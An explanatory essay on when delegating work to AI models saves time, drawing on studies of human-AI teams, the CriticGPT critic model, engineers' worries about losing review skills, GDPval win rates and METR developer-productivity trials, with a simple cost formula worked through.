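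AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers it checked. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

Pairs of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it supports giving people the decisions they are best placed to make, such as what a document should achieve, instead of a veto over every sentence.

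Individual studies show how much the result can vary:

- In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers.
- In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results in social science. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it.
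- A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a test with over 225 radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but they gave its readings too little weight.

People can therefore lose accuracy by trusting a strong AI too little or a weak one too much. Simply showing them the AI's answer doesn't solve this. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes that doing so often helped people little in earlier work on factual questions.

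Combining separate judgements can work better than having one party review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different errors. A person who writes down their own answer before reading the model's keeps their judgement partly independent of it.

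### CriticGPT

A critic model can also help a reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

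In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder such as /safedir_old would also pass.

CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into the Python code than the programmers who reviewed it without help. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote shorter reviews than the model did, and some were unfamiliar with the libraries the code used.

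In another condition, the programmers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Their reviews were more complete than those they wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than the reviews the programmers wrote alone. CriticGPT thus raised the team's detection rate, while the programmers lowered the false alarm rate by deleting bad comments. This division of labour is useful when the generator is strong, because false alarms are most harmful then.

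The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. People who reviewed an answer with a critique reporting a problem agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. A second reviewer without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and a reviewer who reads an objection may be inclined to accept it.

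These results concern short pieces of code and models that are now far out of date. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of the reviews but didn't test whether better reviews led to better programs, which depends on the reviser. Still, these results and the similar gains that Saunders and colleagues found for summaries show that a critic model can help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

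### Losing the ability to review

Reviewing code takes skills that people usually learn by writing it. If a model writes the code, they may lose those skills or never acquire them. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it and that the rest needed supervision.

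One security engineer compared a solution Claude proposed to something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. It was clever but dangerous, and only someone with experience would have seen why.

Several employees described how such experience might fade. An engineer who debugs by hand also reads code and documentation that turn out to be irrelevant, and so gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so engineers who use it can miss this learning. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks Claude how to use it, and can no longer recall the details in conversation. A senior engineer felt able to judge Claude's output only because of years spent writing code without it, and would have been more worried earlier in their career.

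The danger for junior staff may be more serious, since they have no earlier expertise to rely on. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that, after 2022, early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. If firms hire fewer juniors and expect them to know more, as the model predicts, it is unclear where juniors will learn enough to supervise AI.

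Other Anthropic employees were less concerned. Some said they could relearn the skills if necessary, or compared the change to the arrival of programming languages that manage a computer's memory automatically, a task few programmers now do by hand. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers could stop managing memory only since they rarely need to check how the language does it, and most of the staff still had to check Claude's work.

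The study found concern about losing skills but didn't measure whether anyone had lost them. Participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. Newer models have also replaced the ones they used. A direct test would have people review the same kinds of drafts before and after months of delegating their work, and compare their detection and false alarm rates. Some of the engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to keep their skills sharp.

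## When a person should do the task directly

A person who gives a task to a model still has to explain it, wait for the draft and read it. If the draft isn't good enough, they also have to do the task themselves. Delegating saves time only if drafts are acceptable often enough to make up for all the time spent explaining tasks and reading drafts.

### The threshold

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone, m the time to brief the model and wait, v the time to review the draft, and q the chance that the draft is acceptable. A person who tries the model once, and does the task alone if the draft fails, spends on average

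m + v + (1 − q)H.

This is less than H when

q > (m + v)/H.

Suppose briefing takes 5 minutes and review takes 30, so m + v = 35 minutes. For delegation to save time, q must exceed 35/60, or 58%, on a one-hour task and 35/600, or 6%, on a ten-hour task. With a model that succeeds half the time, delegating the one-hour task takes 65 minutes on average, five minutes longer than doing it alone. Delegating the ten-hour task takes 335 minutes on average and saves more than four hours.

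Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same trade-off in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. His three variables are "Human Baseline Time" (H), "Probability of Success" (q) and "AI Process Time" (m + v). He compares a ten-hour task with a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check, and concludes that the one-hour task is worth delegating only if success is very likely, but the formula requires only somewhat better than even odds.

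The 6% figure for the ten-hour task depends on review still taking 30 minutes, and most work of that length would probably take longer to review. If review time grows in proportion to the task, v/H stays the same, and delegating a long task is hardly any easier to justify than delegating a short one. The low threshold applies to long tasks that are quick to check, such as finding and fixing a bug when a single test run can confirm the fix.

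Only time that the person can't use for something else counts toward m. If someone spends five minutes writing a brief and then works on another project for an hour, only the five minutes and the time it takes to switch back count.

Mollick argues that subject expertise makes delegation more worthwhile, because experts write better instructions and judge the results better. That raises q and lowers m and v. But experts also do the task faster, which lowers H and raises the threshold. An expert who can review a report in 20 minutes and write it in 40 has less reason to delegate than a colleague who needs an hour to review it and a day to write it, provided the colleague reviews it well.

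### Trying again

A person whose first draft fails can ask for another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, they make the kth attempt only when the first k − 1 have failed, which has probability (1 − q)^(k−1). Adding up the attempts, and the time to do the task alone if all n fail, gives an average of

(m + v) · [1 − (1 − q)^n]/q + (1 − q)^n · H.

Subtracting this from H gives the time saved:

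[1 − (1 − q)^n] · [H − (m + v)/q].

The first bracket is always positive, so the sign of the second determines whether delegation saves or wastes time. The second bracket is positive when q > (m + v)/H, which is also the threshold for a single try. Allowing retries therefore makes the saving or loss larger, because the first bracket grows with n, but never turns a loss into a saving. With q at 50%, someone who keeps trying until a draft is acceptable spends 70 minutes on average, whatever the length of the task. This is excellent for the ten-hour task but worse than a single try for the one-hour task.

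Taken literally, this means that a person should either never delegate a task or never give up on the model. The conclusion is wrong in practice because attempts at one task aren't independent. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of someone's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and the person can't tell in advance which is which. The first draft has a 50% chance of being acceptable. If it fails, there is a 90% chance that the task is one of the difficult ones, and the chance that a second draft succeeds falls to

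0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%.

For a two-hour task with m + v = 35 minutes, the threshold is 29%, so the first try is worth making but the second is not.

Two drafts with the same mistake suggest a settled misunderstanding more strongly than two drafts with different mistakes. In the feedback experiments by Jiang and colleagues, models whose sampled answers nearly all agreed on a wrong answer hardly ever improved. A retry makes more sense if the person has learned something from the failure, such as a fact missing from the brief. That changes q, so the earlier failure is weaker evidence about the next attempt.

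### GDPval

To apply the rule, a person needs realistic values for H, v and q. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured all three for professional work. This OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in each occupation compared a model's output with a human professional's without being told which was which.

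The experts estimated that one of these tasks took them an average of 404 minutes, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess the result. Counting only review time, the threshold is therefore 109/404, or 27%. At median wages, the costs were $361 and $86, which gives a threshold of 24%.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the savings from a method they call "try n times, then fix it". They use the formula above, where m is the model's running time and q is its win rate w, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. "Fix it" is slightly misleading, because the formula adds the full H after a failure, as if the expert started from scratch. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published ratios.

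| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, unlimited tries | Minutes saved, one try | Minutes saved, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | −60 | −474 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 8 | 23 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 30 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 43 | 113 |

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but trying it once saved an expert only 43 minutes out of 404. GPT-4o was faster still, but trying it once added an hour to the expert's work because its win rate was below the threshold. An expert who kept asking GPT-4o for new drafts would have spent more than twice as long as one who did the task directly.

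The column for unlimited tries is the least believable because its formula treats attempts as independent. If GPT-5 always won on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, one try would save the same 43 minutes, but every retry would fail. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would adjust the prompt after each failure and review the next draft faster, so later attempts should go better than the formula predicts.

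The calculation also multiplies average task length by average success rate, which overstates the work avoided because models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Suppose half the tasks take one hour and the model succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 13 hours and it succeeds on 20%. The averages are seven hours and 40%, which suggests 2.8 hours of work avoided per task. The true figure is 1.6 hours, because the successes are mostly on short tasks. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the expert tries the model on every task, and an expert who delegated only the promising ones would do better.

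The 109 minutes may be too high for someone reviewing work they requested, because the graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its reference files and compare at least two pieces of work. But the calculation leaves out the time to write the brief, and GDPval's briefs were thorough. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, by removing details such as where to find data or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. On a 404-minute task, spending ten more minutes on the brief saves at least that much time if it raises q by 2.5 percentage points.

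A standing instruction can raise q with almost no extra work per task. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and convert each page to an image to inspect the layout. The prompt and some improvements to the surrounding software together raised the win rate by five percentage points, which is worth about 20 minutes per task.

### Winning, tying and being acceptable

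The 2025 win rates are out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the model won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. At 84.9%, one try takes about 170 minutes on average instead of 404, if H and v are unchanged. Reviewing accounts for 109 of those 170 minutes, so halving the review time would now save nearly as much as using a model that never failed.

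These scores include ties, so they are not directly comparable with a rate that counts only wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists ties and wins separately. A tie with an experienced professional is surely still acceptable.

Newer models are probably better, but their developers have mostly stopped publishing this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA, which uses the Elo scale from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which on the usual scale means that its work would be preferred about four times in five. That is a large improvement, but a rating against other models doesn't measure how often the work is good enough to use. According to an EconoTimes article of October 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score.

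Even a human comparison measures something different from q, because a draft can lose to a professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about 48% were "acceptable but subpar", and in the other 23% the expert preferred the model's work. If usable work is enough, GPT-5's q was about 82% rather than 39%, and one try would have saved more than three and a half hours instead of 43 minutes. The person's standard therefore made more difference than the choice between any two models in the table.

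Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing includes a calculation based on GDPval. He takes a seven-hour task, an hour of evaluation and the 72% rate at which GPT-5.2 models beat or tied the experts, and finds that one try saves three hours on average. With those numbers the formula gives

7 − 1 − 0.28 × 7 = 4.0 hours,

less the time to write the prompt. Three hours is the right answer for the times that Patwardhan and colleagues measured, since 404 − 109 − 0.28 × 404 is 182 minutes.

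An average over 44 occupations is also a poor guide to any particular task. The best model on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on a benchmark of specialist work in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. These scores aren't all simple success rates, but the range is wide enough to put some professional tasks well above GDPval's 27% threshold and others well below it. A person's own record of which drafts they accepted is likely to give a better estimate of q than any published score.

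### Editing a flawed draft

The basic rule assumes that a failed draft is worthless. Often a person can correct it in less time than it would take to start again. If editing takes time e, the average becomes m + v + (1 − q)e, and delegation pays when

q > 1 − (H − m − v)/e.

For the one-hour task with 35 minutes of briefing and review, delegation saves time only if q exceeds 58% when editing takes as long as starting again, or 37.5% when editing takes 40 minutes. If editing takes less than 25 minutes, delegation saves time even if no draft is acceptable as it stands.

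When drafts are easy to edit, a first draft is more worth asking for, but a second is less so. Once a person has a draft they can fix in time e, asking for another is worthwhile only if the new draft's chance of success exceeds (m + v)/e. If e is 40 minutes, this threshold is 87.5%. People who keep asking a model to regenerate a nearly finished text would usually do better to correct it by hand.

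Many of GPT-5's failures on GDPval look easy to fix. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted graders' reasons for preferring one piece of work to another. Missing content came up in 5.4% of GPT-5's samples and broken formatting in 5.1%, compared with 2.2% for factual errors. A reviewer can see broken formatting at a glance, but may need as long to find a wrong figure as to calculate it themselves.

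Fast rejection helps too. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to approve a good draft of the one-hour task but can recognise a bad one in 5. With a five-minute brief, the average time for one try is

5 + 30q + 5(1 − q) + 60(1 − q) = 70 − 35q,

which is less than 60 when q exceeds 29%, half the original threshold. This is a good reason to check first whatever is most likely to sink the draft, such as whether it answers the right question.

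Editing time also depends on how bad the draft is. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) timed professional English–Spanish translators as they corrected output from machine translation systems of varying quality. The study measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. Each extra point cut editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3% to 4%. The worst system's output took the most effort to edit and was still the worst after editing. A person can therefore spend longer on a poor draft and still leave more of its faults in place.

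Translation is well suited to editing because a person can check each sentence of the draft against the original. A program or an argument built on a wrong idea may need changes throughout, and e can then exceed H. The person will already have spent time on briefing and review before discovering this, so the only sensible comparison is between the remaining editing and a fresh start.

### Errors that the reviewer misses

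So far the reviewer has always known whether a draft was acceptable. Real reviewers have a detection rate d below 100% and a false alarm rate a above zero. They accept a draft with probability

A = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − d),

where the second term is the chance of accepting a bad one. If each bad draft that gets through costs L, measured in working time, the average saving from one try is

A·H − (m + v) − (1 − q)(1 − d)L.

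If a model has q = 80% and the reviewer is the one from the earlier worked example (d = 70%, a = 20%), the reviewer accepts 70% of drafts. These include the bad drafts it misses, which make up 6% of all drafts.

| | One-hour task | Ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Saving before the cost of missed errors | 7 minutes | 385 minutes |
| Cost per missed error at which the saving disappears | About 2 hours | About 107 hours |

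The one-hour task is not worth delegating if a mistake would take an afternoon to fix, while the ten-hour task is worth delegating unless a mistake would take nearly three weeks of work to fix.

The table assumes that the person would make no serious errors working alone. If 5% of their own work had errors as serious as the model's, the error rate under delegation would be 7.5%, which is the 6% that the reviewer misses plus 5% of the 30% of tasks the person redoes. Only the extra 2.5 points would count against the model, and the ten-hour task would be worth delegating as long as each error led to a loss of no more than about 257 hours. People who count the model's errors that get through review, but not their own errors, will therefore delegate too little.

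About 3% of the losing GPT-5 drafts that experts rated on GDPval, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Examples include a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A reviewer who missed three in ten of these would let one through in every 180 or so tasks. If each task saved 43 minutes, one catastrophe would cancel the savings from all 180 if its harm outweighed about 130 hours of work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out this harm. Reviewers may well catch more than 70% of such glaring errors, but in medicine or law the harm from one could far outweigh 130 hours of work.

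A person who can't judge the work at all is in a different position. Reading the draft then adds nothing, so the real choice is between accepting it unread and doing the task some other way. Accepting unread pays when

q > 1 − (H − m)/L.

Suppose a task would take a person ten hours, the brief takes five minutes, and a bad result would waste 100 hours. Delegating then saves time on average only if q, the probability of a good result, is above 90%. Under the basic rule, which counts only the time to do the task and write the brief, the threshold would be under 1%. Novices take very long to do tasks themselves (their H is very large), so under that rule they should delegate almost everything. The main reason not to is the harm from undetected errors.

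### The value of practice

A person who does a task may become faster at the next one, or better at reviewing a model's attempt at it. Let B be the value of this practice, in future time saved, beyond what they would learn from reviewing a draft. Doing the task alone then has a net cost of H − B, and the threshold becomes

q > (m + v)/(H − B).

If the practice from a one-hour task is worth 20 minutes, q must exceed 87.5% instead of 58%. If it is worth more than 25 minutes, the person shouldn't delegate even to a model that never fails. For a ten-hour task with practice worth two hours, q only has to exceed 7%. The argument for practising is therefore strongest on short tasks.

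B is large for a trainee drafting a first contract and close to zero for someone drafting their hundredth. It is the hardest quantity in the rule to estimate, because the benefit arrives later and may go to someone else, such as a future employer. A firm that looks only at this month's hours will treat it as zero. The engineers at Anthropic who sometimes solve problems without Claude are in effect giving up the time Claude would save them in exchange for B.

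People can also learn from delegating. A reader commenting on Mollick's essay objects that his equation counts every round of briefing and review as overhead, even though explaining an idea and judging the result often change what people want. This objection is fair for open-ended work, but a second round only adds delay when the goal is already fixed, as in filling in a tax form.

### How much time developers saved

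*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which experienced programmers lost time on average when they were allowed to use AI tools, even though people who are free to use or ignore a model should lose none on average if they judge the threshold correctly. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools on each. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

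The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The result fits the rule. These developers knew their code well, so H was small, but they had to explain a lot to the model and read its changes carefully. The threshold was therefore high, and the models of early 2025 often didn't meet it. The mistaken estimates are more worrying than the slowdown, because people who can't tell afterwards whether delegating saved time can't get better at judging when to delegate.

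Later results are more favourable to AI but much harder to interpret. From August 2025, METR ran a larger study with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
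|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The bigger problem is that some developers refused to take part because they had become unwilling to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. By the rule, AI helps most on these tasks, so the study probably understates the benefit of AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this selection bias worse.

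Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to report how long a task took. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they could use AI, so the finished work wasn't always equivalent. Becker and colleagues believe that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but consider their data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

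*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the experiment's data, estimates a 6% speed-up from AI overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before the random assignment, would be substantially shorter with AI. Developers seem to have been somewhat able to predict which tasks to delegate, though the gain was modest even on the tasks they thought most suitable. The estimate for the developer who benefited most is 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

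METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show whether either group did better than a person working alone. It suggests that a threshold someone worked out with one model may be badly out of date when the next one is released.
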